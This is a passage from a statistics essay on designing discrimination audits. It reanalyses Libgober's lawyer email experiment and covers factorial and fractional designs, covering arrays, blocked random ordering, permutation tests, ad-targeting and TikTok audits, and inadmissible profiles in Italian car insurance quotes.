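*Getting a Lawyer While Black* (Libgober, 2020) reports an experiment small enough to work through by hand. Libgober emailed 96 Californian criminal lawyers in private practice. The sender claimed to be a 34-year-old medical sales representative whom the police had stopped for drunk driving, and asked whether the lawyer could take the case. Each email came from Latoya Jackson, Darnell Jackson, Laurie McCarthy or Brad McCarthy, and gave an income of about $40,000 or $80,000. The emails were otherwise identical. Libgober sent each of the eight versions to 12 randomly chosen lawyers and recorded whether they replied.

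Stating the income makes lawyers less likely to guess a client's wealth from the name, though they may still infer other things from the name.

Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025) reanalysed the results in *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response*. They labelled each profile with three digits, for race (0 black, 1 white), gender (0 female, 1 male) and income (0 low, 1 high). In the table, a minus sign means level 0 of a factor and a plus sign means level 1.

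| Profile | Client | Replies out of 12 | Race | Gender | Income | Gender × income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | black woman, $40,000 | 2 | − | − | − | + |
| 001 | black woman, $80,000 | 2 | − | − | + | − |
| 010 | black man, $40,000 | 2 | − | + | − | − |
| 011 | black man, $80,000 | 3 | − | + | + | + |
| 100 | white woman, $40,000 | 5 | + | − | − | + |
| 101 | white woman, $80,000 | 2 | + | − | + | − |
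| 110 | white man, $40,000 | 5 | + | + | − | − |
| 111 | white man, $80,000 | 6 | + | + | + | + |

Each column of signs is a *contrast*, a set of weights that add up to zero. With K factors at two levels each, the formula for any effect is

effect = (λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + … + λ_J y_J) / 2ᴷ⁻¹,

where J = 2ᴷ is the number of profiles, y_j is the result for profile j, and λ_j is +1 or −1 according to the sign in that row. Here K = 3, so the divisor is 4. The results are reply rates, which means dividing the counts by 12 as well. For race,

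(−2 − 2 − 2 − 3 + 5 + 2 + 5 + 6) / (12 × 4) = 9/48 = 0.1875.

White clients got replies from 37.5% of lawyers and black clients from 18.75%, and the main effect of race is the difference.

The signs for an interaction come from multiplying the signs of its factors row by row. In profile 001, for instance, gender is minus and income is plus, so gender × income is minus. The last column of the table gives

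(2 − 2 − 2 + 3 + 5 − 2 − 5 + 6) / 48 = 5/48 = 0.1042.

This agrees with Yates's definition of an interaction as half the difference between two effects. Among clients on $40,000, men and women each got 7 replies from 24 lawyers, so the gender effect was zero. Among clients on $80,000, men got 9 and women 4, an effect of 5/24, or 0.2083. The interaction is half the difference between these effects, or 0.1042. A higher income seems to have helped men and hurt women, which is hard to explain if lawyers care only whether a client can pay.

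The race estimate is unaffected by any preference for men because the design is balanced. Two of the four white clients and two of the four black clients are men. If every lawyer were 10 points more likely to answer a man, the averages for white and black clients would both rise by 5 points and the difference would stay the same. Multiplying the race and gender columns row by row gives four +1s and four −1s, which sum to zero. Columns with this property are *orthogonal*. All seven effect columns of the full design are orthogonal to one another, so the auditor can estimate each effect without mixing in the others.

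The eight reply rates can be calculated from the seven effects and the overall average. The rate for any profile is the average plus or minus half of each effect, with the signs taken from that profile's row. Profile 111 has a plus for all seven effects, so its rate is the average of 28.1% plus half the sum of the effects, 21.9 percentage points, which gives the observed 50%.

Factors with more levels need more contrasts, always one fewer than the number of levels. Six birthplaces therefore give five comparisons with Milan.

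### Chance and sample size

Some lawyers answer most emails and others answer hardly any, so a gap between two groups of lawyers can arise by luck. The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth for this reason. If a share p_j of the n lawyers who received profile j replied, the variance within that group is s_j² = n p_j(1 − p_j)/(n − 1), and for eight profiles

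standard error = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₈²)/(16n)].

With n = 12, the standard error is 0.0917. It is the same for all seven effects because each uses all eight groups with equal weight. The race effect is 2.04 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.041. Pashley and colleagues note that the formula tends to overstate the standard error if lawyers differ in how they react to race, so the p-value is, if anything, a little too high.

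| Effect | Estimate | p-value | p-value after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.1875 | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.1042 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Income | −0.0208 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Race × gender | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Race × income | −0.0625 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Gender × income | 0.1042 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Race × gender × income | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 1 |

The last column adjusts the p-values for the number of tests. If none of the seven effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. For race, this gives 7 × 0.041 = 0.29, which is no longer significant.

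Pashley and colleagues think the correction is too strict here, because most effects in a factorial experiment are negligible and testing them inflates the p-value of the one that matters. A better reason to leave the race result uncorrected is that race was the study's primary question, while gender and income were secondary. That reason does not apply to an auditor who finds one significant interaction after looking through twenty.

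The race result is fragile even without the correction. Libgober's article reports a 40% reply rate for white names, which implies 19 replies, and p = 0.038 from Fisher's exact test. With the reanalysed counts of 18 replies against 9, the same test gives about 0.07. Libgober had also planned to keep emailing batches of 96 lawyers until a substantial effect appeared or the data could rule out a large one. He argues that this needed no adjustment because the first batch was already significant. But a plan that allows repeated tests raises the chance of a false positive, to about 8% with just two looks at the data, each at the 5% level.

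More data helped more than any correction could. Libgober sent the same emails to the next 96 Californian lawyers and found a gap of only 6.25 points. The gap across both batches was 12.5 points (p = 0.062). He also sent the original 96 a different email with new names, and they answered 56.2% of white clients and 27.1% of black ones. Pooling all 288 Californian emails gives a gap of 18 points (p = 0.001), although this counts some lawyers twice. The evidence that these Californian lawyers discriminated is therefore fairly good. In Florida, however, a study of 899 lawyers found no sign that they favoured white clients, and when 146 white criminal lawyers there received the original Californian email, they answered black clients slightly more often (21.9% against 15.1%, p = 0.40).

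The first batch was too small to support many firm conclusions. The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. If the true race effect is 0.1875, an experiment with 96 lawyers has a power of 0.53. For effects of 0.1042, like those of gender and gender × income, the power is 0.21. Low power also makes significant results misleading, because only estimates that happen to be large pass the test. We would therefore expect a drop like the one in the next batch, where the estimated race effect fell from 18.75 points to 6.25.

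Pashley and colleagues calculated that a future experiment would need 768 lawyers, or 96 for each profile, to have about an 80% chance of detecting all three effects (race, gender and gender × income). An experiment of that size would almost certainly detect the race effect and would have an 89% chance of detecting the gender effect. With the Bonferroni correction, the required number of lawyers rises to 1,152.

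These figures are correct only if the true effects equal the estimates from the first 96 lawyers, which is an optimistic assumption. An auditor interested only in race could get 80% power with about 180 lawyers if the effect is 18.75 points, but would need about 405 if it is 12.5. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many lawyers.

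Interactions are the hardest effects to estimate from a small sample, because they are often smaller than main effects. In Libgober's first batch, the race gap was 25 points for men and 12.5 for women. *Are Lawyers' Case Selection Decisions Biased?*, a much larger email experiment on injury cases, also found fewer replies to black and Hispanic clients, but largely because lawyers favoured white women. The difference between men and women in the smaller experiment was probably noise, though both patterns could be real, since the two experiments covered different kinds of legal work.

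### Programs can answer every version

Each lawyer received only one version of the original email, because a second copy under another name would have revealed the test. Pashley and colleagues treat each lawyer as having eight *potential outcomes*, one for each version, but researchers can observe only one of them. They can therefore estimate the average effect of race but not the effect on any particular lawyer.

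Different patterns of behavior among lawyers can produce the same average effect. Leaving gender and income aside, a gap of 18.75 points could mean that 18.75% of lawyers answer only white clients and the rest treat both groups alike. It could also mean that 37.5% answer only white clients, 18.75% answer only black clients, and the rest treat both groups alike. Both patterns would produce the reply rates that Libgober observed.

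An auditor can send a program all eight versions and see the effect of race for every combination of gender and income without comparing different groups of subjects. If the program always gives the same answer to the same query, eight queries determine all seven effects exactly for those profiles. Random assignment also matters less, because Libgober needed it to make the groups of lawyers comparable, while someone testing a program needs it only for the order of the queries.

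Thousands of queries to one insurer's program provide evidence only about that insurer, whereas Libgober tested 96 decision-makers and could draw some conclusions about Californian criminal lawyers as a group.

Some lawyers wrote more than 500 words to a client who did not exist, and Libgober kept the experiment small partly to spare lawyers' time. But a full factorial design doesn't require more lawyers. Spreading 96 lawyers over eight profiles estimates the race effect about as precisely as spreading them over four, because the precision depends on the total number of lawyers. With a program, each additional profile requires another query, so auditors have a reason to leave some out.

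### The price of sending half the profiles

A *fractional factorial design* contains only a chosen part of the full grid. Suppose Libgober had used only profiles 001, 010, 100 and 111. They look like a good selection. Each level of each factor appears twice, and any two factors appear in all four combinations of their levels. The race estimate from these four is

(5/12 + 6/12)/2 − (2/12 + 2/12)/2 = 0.2917.

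The full design gave 0.1875, and the extra 0.1042 is exactly the gender × income interaction. In the table of signs, the race and gender × income columns both read −, −, +, + for these four profiles, so the estimate is the sum of both effects. Statisticians call this *aliasing*, and no later analysis of the same four results can separate the two effects.

With the other four profiles (000, 011, 101 and 110), the two columns have opposite signs, and the estimate is 0.1875 − 0.1042 = 0.0833. An auditor who emailed only the 48 lawyers in the first half would have reported a 29-point race gap with a p-value of about 0.03, while one who emailed only the other 48 would have reported 8 points with a p-value of about 0.5. The difference between the halves may be due to chance, since the interaction is not significant. But if the interaction is real, emailing more lawyers within either half would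 not remove the bias.

The other estimates have the same defect. In the first half, the gender estimate includes the race × income interaction, and the income estimate includes the race × gender interaction.

NIST demonstrates the half design on eight made-up results and says that either half gives similar estimates. This is true for the first factor, where the halves give 8 and 9 and the full design gives 8.5. But for the second factor, the halves give 16 and −13, while the full design gives 1.5. An engineer who ran only one half would think this factor was the most important of the three, and whether they thought to turn it up or down would depend on which half they ran.

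The remedy is to choose the fraction so that the important effects share their signs with effects "thought to be negligible" (*Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies*, 2024). This is easier with more factors. Half of a five-factor design, 16 of the 32 profiles, can mix each main effect only with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction only with a three-factor one. Engineers generally assume, usually correctly, that such high-order interactions are close to zero.

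Auditors have less reason to assume that interactions are negligible, because interactions are much of what an audit is meant to detect. The invented lender who charges women more only if they have temporary jobs produces an interaction, and a rule with more conditions produces a higher-order one. The half design also contains no protected pair, because any two of the profiles 001, 010, 100 and 111 differ in two features. The auditor could therefore never point to two clients who differ only in race.

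An auditor who has to save queries should therefore drop some contexts and keep every protected version of the rest. With three two-level context factors, for example, using four contexts instead of eight halves the number of queries and still gives a complete set of protected pairs in each context. The estimate of the race effect then also includes the interaction of race with all three context factors together, but no other interaction. The interaction of race with any one context factor can't be separated from the three-way interaction of race with the other two.

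Running only a fraction of the combinations does not change what the effects mean. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) points out that the effect being estimated still depends on the combinations that were not run. The race effect is still an average over all eight kinds of client, including the four left out of the experiment.

### Covering arrays

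Software testers have cut grids down much further because they have a different aim, which is to find out whether any combination of settings makes a program fail. Their main tool is the *covering array*, a list of tests in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the strength of the array, and an array of strength 2 is called pairwise.

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two internet protocols. Four tests cover every pair of settings: Windows with Intel and IPv4, Windows with AMD and IPv6, Linux with Intel and IPv6, and Linux with AMD and IPv4. These tests follow the same pattern as profiles 000, 011, 101 and 110 of the email test.

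As the number of factors grows, covering arrays become far smaller than any design that could estimate effects. An *orthogonal array* of strength 2 must contain every pair of levels equally often, while a covering array only has to contain each pair at least once. According to *Combinatorial testing*, 35 two-level factors need 36 tests in an orthogonal array but only 8 in a covering array, and 1,000 factors need 1,004 and 14. In the paper's main example, testers chose 34 settings of XGBoost, a machine-learning library, with about 155 billion combinations. They covered every pair of levels in 24 tests and every set of three in 72.

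Such small arrays work because simple combinations cause most faults. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports that NIST studies between 1999 and 2004 traced most software failures to one or two parameters, and progressively fewer to three or more. By 2009 nobody had seen a fault that required a combination of seven parameters. NIST adds that in several studies, arrays of strength 4 to 6 caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught, but warns that they are not guaranteed to do so.

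A covering array cannot replace a factorial design when the auditor wants to estimate effects. With 35 two-level factors, there are 36 unknowns (the average and 35 main effects) even if no interactions exist. The covering array's eight tests cannot determine them all, which is why the orthogonal array has 36 tests. *TestifAI* (2026) makes a related criticism of the use of these methods on deep-learning systems, that they aim at coverage and do not model how interactions affect behaviour.

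A tester also has to know the right answer to each test to recognise a failure, and no outsider knows the right premium for a 32-year-old Neapolitan with a Fiat Panda. An auditor can avoid this problem by building the array from the context factors only and submitting each context with every combination of protected attributes. A failure is then a pair of submissions that differ only in protected attributes but get different answers.

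*FairSense* (2025), a method for analysing the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, covers all pairs of ten two-level parameters with 12 configurations instead of 1,024, and six would be enough. If an auditor used six such contexts and sent each as a man and as a woman, the test would take 12 queries instead of 2,048. Suppose the lender adds a surcharge for women who have a temporary job and live in the south. At least one of the six contexts must combine those two features, so comparing the man's and woman's results for that context will reveal the surcharge unless noise hides it or another rule cancels it. The test may miss a surcharge that requires three context features at once.

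If one pair out of six differs, the auditor knows that the lender uses gender but not which of the ten features triggers the surcharge, how many women pay it or how large it is in other contexts. The auditor can then change the other features of that pair one at a time, or run a full factorial design on the few features that look suspicious.

The guarantee also depends on how the auditor divides a profile into factors. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests AI models that answer questions about images, makes this point about changes to an image. If each image variant is one level of a single factor, a pairwise array must combine every image variant with every text variant. Splitting that factor into type of change and strength allows a smaller array but weakens the guarantee. In car insurance, an auditor who treats fuel, engine size and age of the car as three factors can cover all pairs of their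 levels without sending a profile for an old diesel with a large engine.

The same paper runs the full design and uses the results to measure what a reduced set of tests finds and misses. An auditor who plans to check an insurer every month could also run the full design once, then see whether a reduced set would have found the same violations.

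## Blocks, random order and control queries

A live pricing system can change while an auditor is testing it. Fabris and colleagues planned for drift, A/B tests and *session effects*, in which the time a visitor has spent on the website affects the price. Any of the three can give two identical drivers different prices, which an auditor could mistake for discrimination.

### What a protected pair cancels

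Suppose that the price y has three parts:

y = f(s, x) + g(t) + e.

Here f(s, x) is the system's normal price for protected features s and context x, g(t) is whatever the moment t adds to everybody's price, and e is noise that varies from query to query. Subtracting the two prices in a protected pair gives

y₁ − y₂ = [f(s, x) − f(s′, x)] + [g(t₁) − g(t₂)] + (e₁ − e₂).

The first bracket is the effect of the protected feature, which is zero if the insurer satisfies fairness through unawareness. The second bracket is the change in g between the two queries. If the insurer raised every price by €50 on Tuesday, both prices in a pair queried on Wednesday include the rise, and the subtraction removes it. A rise affects the difference only if it happens between the two queries.

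If a site running an A/B test keeps each visitor on one version for a whole session, both halves of a pair get the same version and its effect cancels. This isn't guaranteed for a pair that spans two sessions, as a few may have in the 2020 audit. If the site instead picks a version for each request, the difference between versions adds to the noise.

Under the model, time adds the same amount to every price. If prices instead rose by 10%, a true gap of €80 would become €88, a small error by the standards of these audits. A change in f itself is a bigger problem. If an insurer stopped using birthplace halfway through the audit, the average surcharge would be half its old level, an amount that no driver ever paid. Plotting the difference in each block against the date would reveal the change.

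### The two-loop procedure

The procedure goes through the contexts in random order. For each context, it sends every protected combination, also in random order.

```
contexts = all admissible combinations of the context factors
shuffle(contexts)                        # order of the blocks
for x in contexts:
    block = all combinations of the protected features
    shuffle(block)                       # order within this block
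    for s in block:
        save(time, s, x, submit(s, x))
    s = first item of block
    save(time, s, x, submit(s, x))       # control query
```

The program has to reshuffle the protected combinations for every block. If it shuffled them once and reused the order, two combinations that landed in the first and last slots would stay there for the whole audit. The program should also save the time of each query, since the auditor will need it to look for drift.

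In *Must We Randomize Our Experiment?*, the statistician George Box compares running trials in random order within blocks to running all the trials of method A, then all those of method B, and so on. With the second, systematic plan, any change over time looks like a difference between the methods. Box adds that a block can also be a set of runs on one machine or by one operator. Similarly, an auditor who uses several internet addresses should keep each block on a single address.

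An auditor could also alternate, sending the man first in one block and the woman first in the next. This cancels a steady drift, but it can fail if the system changes on a regular cycle. If a block takes half an hour and the site updates its prices on the hour, the update may always fall in a block where the woman comes first. A random order has no regular pattern that could match the cycle. It also justifies calculating a p-value. According to *A fresh look at the basic principles*, the main function of Fisher's random assignment was to give a sound basis for estimating error.

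### A drift of ten cents per query

The benefit is easy to calculate when the drift is steady. Suppose an insurer ignores gender, but every price rises by €0.10 with each query. Over the audit's 180 blocks of 12 queries, prices rise by €216 in total, leaving out the control queries. Suppose we then take one gender pair from each block, such as the man and the woman born in Milan.

If the auditor always puts the woman in slot 1 and the man in slot 12, the man pays 11 × €0.10 = €1.10 more in every block, even though the insurer ignores gender. The mean of the 180 differences is also €1.10, and adding more blocks doesn't change it. With no other noise, all 180 differences have the same sign, so a sign test would falsely indicate a gender effect, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴.

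With random order, the two queries land in slots i and j of a block with n slots. Of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of slots, n − d are exactly d apart. The average squared distance is therefore

E[(i − j)²] = Σ d²(n − d) / [n(n − 1)/2] = n(n + 1)/6,

where the sum runs from d = 1 to n − 1. For n = 12 this is 12 × 13/6 = 26, and its square root is 5.1 slots, or €0.51. The error in a single pair averages zero, because the woman is as likely to come first as the man, and €0.51 is its standard deviation. For the mean of 180 pairs, the standard deviation is €0.51/√180, or about €0.04.

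The same formula applies when an auditor puts all 2,160 queries in one random order without blocks. Here n = 2,160, and the typical distance between the halves of a pair is 882 queries.

| Order of the queries | Typical error in one pair | Typical error in the mean of 180 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with the pair in slots 1 and 12 | €1.10 | €1.10 |
| One random order, reused in every block | €0.51 | €0.51 |
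| New random order in every block | €0.51 | €0.04 |
| All 2,160 queries shuffled, no blocks | €88.20 | €6.57 |

An error of €6.57 in the mean might be tolerable, but an error of €88.20 in each pair would make the count of ties useless. Within a block, drift can separate two prices by at most €1.10, so every pair ties to within €5. Without blocks, the two queries would be within 50 queries of each other in only about 5% of pairs, and the prices in the other 95% would differ by more than €5. Control pairs sent at random times would differ just as much, so a careful auditor would at least learn that the test had failed.

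Blocking also limits the effect of sudden changes. If the insurer raises all prices by €20 once, halfway through the audit, the rise can fall between the two queries of a pair in at most one block. Without blocks, it would fall between the queries of about half of all pairs.

Blocking makes comparisons between levels of the context factors less precise. An auditor comparing residents of Milan with residents of Naples has to use different blocks, which may be days apart. In the 2020 design each city has 60 blocks. With the blocks in random order, the drift gives this comparison a typical error of €11.42, whereas shuffling all the queries individually would reduce it to €3.29. The larger error is worth accepting because living in Naples can add hundreds of euros to a premium, and the auditor is mainly looking for small effects of protected features.

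Leaving the blocks in the order a simple program generates them would be a mistake, though. If city is the outermost factor, the program sends all 60 Milan blocks before the 60 Naples blocks, and the drift adds €144 to the difference between the two cities.

### Reshuffling labels within blocks

The auditor can use a *permutation test* to decide whether an observed difference is too large to be chance. If the insurer ignores gender, the price in each slot would have been the same whichever driver the auditor had sent. The auditor can therefore repeat the random shuffle on the labels "man" and "woman" and recalculate the difference. The p-value is the share of all such reshuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

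The reshuffles must stay within blocks, as the original shuffle did. Suppose an auditor has five blocks with one man and one woman in each. The man's price is €500 in the first block and rises by €40 from each block to the next, and the woman always pays €10 more than the man. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the labels within blocks. Only the real assignment gives a mean difference as high as €10, because any swap turns one of the +€10 differences into −€10. The p-value is 1/32, or 0.03. (This counts only differences against women. An auditor who had no particular direction in mind should double it.)

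If the auditor ignored the blocks, there would be 252 ways to choose which five of the ten prices belong to women. In 105 of them, the women's average exceeds the men's by €10 or more because the women's prices include more of the high ones from late queries. The p-value would be 105/252, or 0.42, and the auditor would miss a surcharge that appeared in every block.

For k blocks of m queries there are (m!)ᵏ possible reshuffles. With 180 blocks of 12, that number has 1,563 digits, so a program draws a large random sample of the reshuffles. Reshuffling all the queries within each block tests whether the insurer ignores both gender and birthplace. To test gender alone, the auditor should swap each man only with the woman in the same block who was born in the same place, which leaves any effect of birthplace untouched.

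### Job ads for men and women

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) brought blocked permutation tests to the study of web advertising. Among other things, they tested whether Google showed different ads to men and women. Their software, AdFisher, simulated each user with a separate browser that had no history, and set the user's gender on Google's Ad Settings page.

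Their hardware and network could run only ten browsers at a time, and ads change too much from day to day to compare browsers run on different days. So they treated each batch of ten as a block and randomly set half of its browsers to female and half to male. By adding blocks, they could collect as much data as they liked while comparing only browsers that had run at the same time.

The May 2014 experiment used 100 such blocks. All 1,000 browsers visited the top 100 websites about employment and then collected ads on the *Times of India* website. A program learned from 900 of the browsers to guess a browser's gender from its ads. It guessed correctly for 93% of the remaining 100, where chance would give about 50%. Because these 100 browsers were not used for learning, coincidences in the learning data could not inflate the program's accuracy.

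AdFisher reshuffled the labels within blocks a million times and reported a p-value of 0.0000053. This is the cautious upper limit that results when none of the million reshuffles does as well as the real labels. It is still far below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the five experiments on gender.

The main difference was in two ads for a career coaching service that promised jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible.

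None of the other four gender experiments gave a significant result. When the researchers repeated the same experiment in July, the program classified gender correctly only 55% of the time (p = 0.20). The coaching service had almost stopped advertising, and its ads appeared 48 times. All 48 went to the male group, but only 15 browsers saw them, so the evidence is weaker than the 48 appearances suggest.

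### Pairs that copy each other

A browser that gets an ad once is likely to get it again, so ads shown to the same browser are not independent evidence. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, reloaded a news page 200 times in two browsers and found that each browser got certain kinds of ads for a while and then other kinds.

They also measured how badly this can mislead a statistical test. They repeatedly split ten browsers into two groups and treated both groups identically, so any significant difference was a false alarm. Each of the three permutation tests, which compared whole browsers, gave one false alarm. A chi-squared test, which treated every ad as independent, gave 12. The main version of the experiment had 20 such comparisons, for which a test at the 5% level should give about one false alarm.

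The sign test on insurance quotes has a similar weakness. Suppose an insurer ignores birthplace but charges women more in 100 of the 180 contexts and men more in the other 80. Each block contains six gender pairs, one for each birthplace, and all six agree. A sign test on all 1,080 pairs therefore counts every context six times. It compares 600 pairs with 480 and gives p = 0.0003, which looks like strong evidence that the insurer tends to charge women more. With one result per block, the test compares 100 with 80 and gives p = 0.16.

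If the insurer ignores gender altogether, random order alone decides which half of each pair costs more, so the six pairs in a block act like separate coin tosses. The sign test on pairs is therefore a valid test of whether gender affects the price anywhere. Most readers will take the result as showing whether women usually pay more, but the test is not valid for that question. To test that, the auditor should first reduce each block to one number, such as the average of its six differences.

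The five birthplace comparisons in the 2020 audit also depend on one another because they all use the prices for drivers born in Milan, so one abnormal price in that group changes all five.

### Carry-over and detection

A query can also affect the answer to the next one, which is called *carry-over*. In tests on web ads, simulated users can influence each other even when they share no cookies or history. Tschantz and colleagues found that browsers that each ran alone saw 37 different ads between them, while browsers that each ran alongside seven others saw only 25. They repeated the test three times and found a gap in the same direction each time.

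If every query changes the next price by the same amount, random order handles this like any other session effect. Carry-over is harder to handle when it depends on who came before. Suppose a quote is €12 higher whenever the previous query in the block came from a man. In a block of six men and six women, any of six men could come just before a given woman, but only five could come just before a given man. On average, women are therefore quoted €6 extra and men €5. This €1 bias is the same in every block, so more data will not remove it. With only one man and one woman per block, the bias would be €6.

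A system that does not use gender cannot produce this pattern, because the previous driver's gender would not affect it either. This kind of carry-over can therefore distort the size of a real gender effect but cannot create a false one. Permutation tests remain valid when queries affect one another, which is one reason Tschantz and colleagues recommend them.

Even so, customers may never encounter the effect. A block looks like one visitor changing gender and birthplace a dozen times, and a fraud filter might well respond by raising the price. The auditor would then be right that the system uses gender but wrong to conclude that this makes women or foreigners pay more.

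Opening a fresh browser for each query, as AdFisher did for each simulated user, makes carry-over less likely. However, the two queries in a pair may then get different versions in an A/B test, which adds noise. An easier check is to look only at the first query of each block, since no earlier query in that block could have influenced it. In the 2020 design that would give 180 prices, about half of them for women. These prices come from different contexts, so the comparison is much weaker, but a large effect in the full data should still be visible.

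Random order also doesn't help if the system recognises the test. Datta and colleagues point out that Google might have noticed that all their browsers shared one internet address and stopped varying the ads, in which case the experiment would have missed a real effect. An audit could also find discrimination that happens only during testing, though a company would have little reason to do this. An auditor who slows down to avoid attention should pause between blocks, because prices may drift during a pause within one.

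Sometimes what an auditor's accounts do has no effect on a platform's choices. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to reproduce earlier studies of how the app chooses videos. They ran two automated accounts at the same time, a control and one that differed from it in a single respect, such as its location or whether it liked certain videos. The work took about nine person-months, partly because the website had changed so much that they had to rewrite the audit's code.

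One of the earlier studies found that following an account influenced the recommendations most. In early 2025, how long a user watched a video mattered most. But the researchers then used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts, which suggested that the app may have disregarded some of the likes and follows. The follow button on the website did not seem to work even for ordinary users. A weak effect of following could therefore mean that TikTok gives follows little weight, or that it never registered them.

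Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their scenarios within a short period and found no significant differences, so noise probably does not explain why their results differed from those of the earlier studies. Changes in the app, its videos or the method could each explain it. They also found that measuring the same recommendations differently could lead to completely different findings. Like the job ads that nearly disappeared between May and July, these results suggest that an audit describes a system at one time. An insurance tariff may well change less often than a video feed, but an auditor has to repeat the test to find out.

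### What control pairs measure

Ad researchers have also used repeated profiles to measure noise. Tschantz and colleagues describe a study by Guha and colleagues that ran one profile in two browsers and a different profile in a third. If the third differed from the first by more than the first two differed from each other, Guha's team attributed the extra difference to the profile. The idea is sound, but three browsers are too few because they can be put in only six orders, so a permutation test could never give a p-value below 1/6.

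In the two-loop procedure, a control pair always occupies slots 1 and 13, so it is more exposed to drift than a protected pair, whose halves are on average 4.3 slots apart. With a drift of €0.10 per query, the control pairs all differ by €1.20, compared with a typical €0.51 for protected pairs. This bias is useful because it makes the auditor less likely to blame the insurer. Since the control query always comes last, the average control difference divided by 12 estimates the drift per query.

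With more control pairs, an audit can rule out lower rates of noise. If none of 180 control pairs differs, noise could still affect up to about 1.7% of pairs (at 95% confidence). With 71 pairs, the number in the 2020 audit, the limit is about 4%. Because the blocks were in random order, those 71 were a fair sample of the contexts, though not of the dates. Including a control query in every block adds only 8% to the cost of the audit.

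Control pairs can also make a system look steadier than it is. Some websites store the answer to a request and return it when the same request arrives again. The two queries in a control pair then get identical prices, while the two queries in a protected pair each get a newly calculated price with its own noise. The auditor would wrongly attribute that noise to gender or birthplace. Repeating some queries hours later in a new browser would help expose this, although the delay leaves more time for drift.

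Noise may also depend on the driver. For example, one insurer's system might run an extra database check for foreign-born drivers and sometimes respond too late, so their quotes would go missing more often. With one randomly chosen control query per block, each of the 12 combinations of gender and birthplace gets only about 15 control pairs in the whole audit, too few to measure the noise for each combination separately. An auditor who suspects such a problem should send more repeats for the affected group.

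Control pairs cannot detect disturbances that affect both halves equally. If the site recognises the auditor and shows a standard price for the whole session, both the control pairs and the protected pairs will match.

### When blocks are unnecessary

Blocks, random order and control queries are unnecessary for a program that cannot change during the test. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) considers scientific simulations that give identical output every time they run with the same input. An auditor with a copy of a pricing model on their own computer is in the same position. In the equation for y, g(t) and e are zero, so the difference within a protected pair is exactly the effect of the protected feature. One query per profile is enough, in any order, and a difference of a single cent shows that the model breaks the rule.

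*Generative Models* (2022) likewise notes that experiments of this kind rarely need blocking or randomisation, and that the skill lies in choosing the inputs. An auditor can therefore use the saved queries to test more contexts, though it is still worth running a few profiles twice to confirm that the answers are identical.

Some fixed programs give random answers, as language models often do. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (Baker, Barbillon and colleagues, 2020) describes the output of such programs as an average plus noise, with no term for time. The auditor then has to repeat queries, which leaves fewer runs for testing new profiles. Blocks are still unnecessary as long as each run starts afresh and the noise is independent from one answer to the next. A model that the auditor can reach only over the internet does not count as fixed, because its owner can replace it between queries.

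## Profiles the system does not allow

A full factorial design needs an answer for every combination of levels, but many systems accept only some of them. An *inadmissible combination* is one that a law, a rule or the system's own form excludes. If the exclusion involves only context factors, leaving these profiles out does little harm to an audit, though it can distort the estimated effects of those factors. An exclusion that involves a protected feature does more harm.

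### Where the gaps come from

The 2020 audit of Italian car insurance left out 18-year-olds with the powerful Fiat Bravo because the law does not let them drive it. An auditor should read such a law closely before deleting profiles. This one depends on how long a driver has held a licence, not on age. Before a reform in 2024, according to the Italian police (Polizia di Stato), drivers in their first year with a licence could not use a car with more than 55 kilowatts per tonne or more than 70 kilowatts in total. A 75-kilowatt car weighing 1.5 tonnes therefore broke the rule, even though it had only 50 kilowatts per tonne.

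The 18-year-olds in the audit had held their licences for 0 years, so the ban on new drivers using powerful cars covered all of them. The auditors could have kept the powerful car at every age by using 19-year-olds who had passed the test more than a year earlier. Law 177/2024 amended Article 117 of the highway code, which contains the limits, according to ACI's *Limitazioni per i neopatentati*. The reform extended the ban from one year to three and set the limit at 75 kilowatts per tonne, as Trasporti-Italia's *Nuovo Codice della Strada, Neopatentati* reports. An audit using this approach would therefore now need older drivers.

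Other profiles are logically impossible, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years of driving experience. Some combinations that look impossible are admissible, such as an 18-year-old in claims class 4, because new drivers can take over a relative's class. Without that rule, the driver would have had to start in class 14 at the age of eight and move one class a year.

A form's menus and error messages can also limit the profiles auditors can submit. A lender's website might reject any request for a loan of more than five times the applicant's income. The comparison site in the 2020 audit offered only "female" and "male", so the auditors could not test how insurers treat anyone else.

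Finally, some fields apply only to some people. One insurer's own website had a field for the year of arrival in Italy, which is relevant only to drivers born abroad. A driver born in Milan has no year of arrival, so it can't be combined with every birthplace as an ordinary factor would be. With three Italian birthplaces, three foreign ones and two years of arrival, there are 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 versions of each driver instead of 6 × 2 = 12.

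This also complicates the comparison between birthplaces, because a driver born in Ghana and one born in Milan now differ in two answers. The auditor can check whether the year of arrival matters by comparing drivers born in Ghana who arrived in different years. For the comparison with Milan, the best year to enter is the driver's year of birth, which describes someone who has lived in Italy since infancy. Fabris and colleagues entered 2004, which made the driver about 16 on arrival, so an insurer could still argue that the driver grew up with different traffic.

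### Counting the profiles that remain

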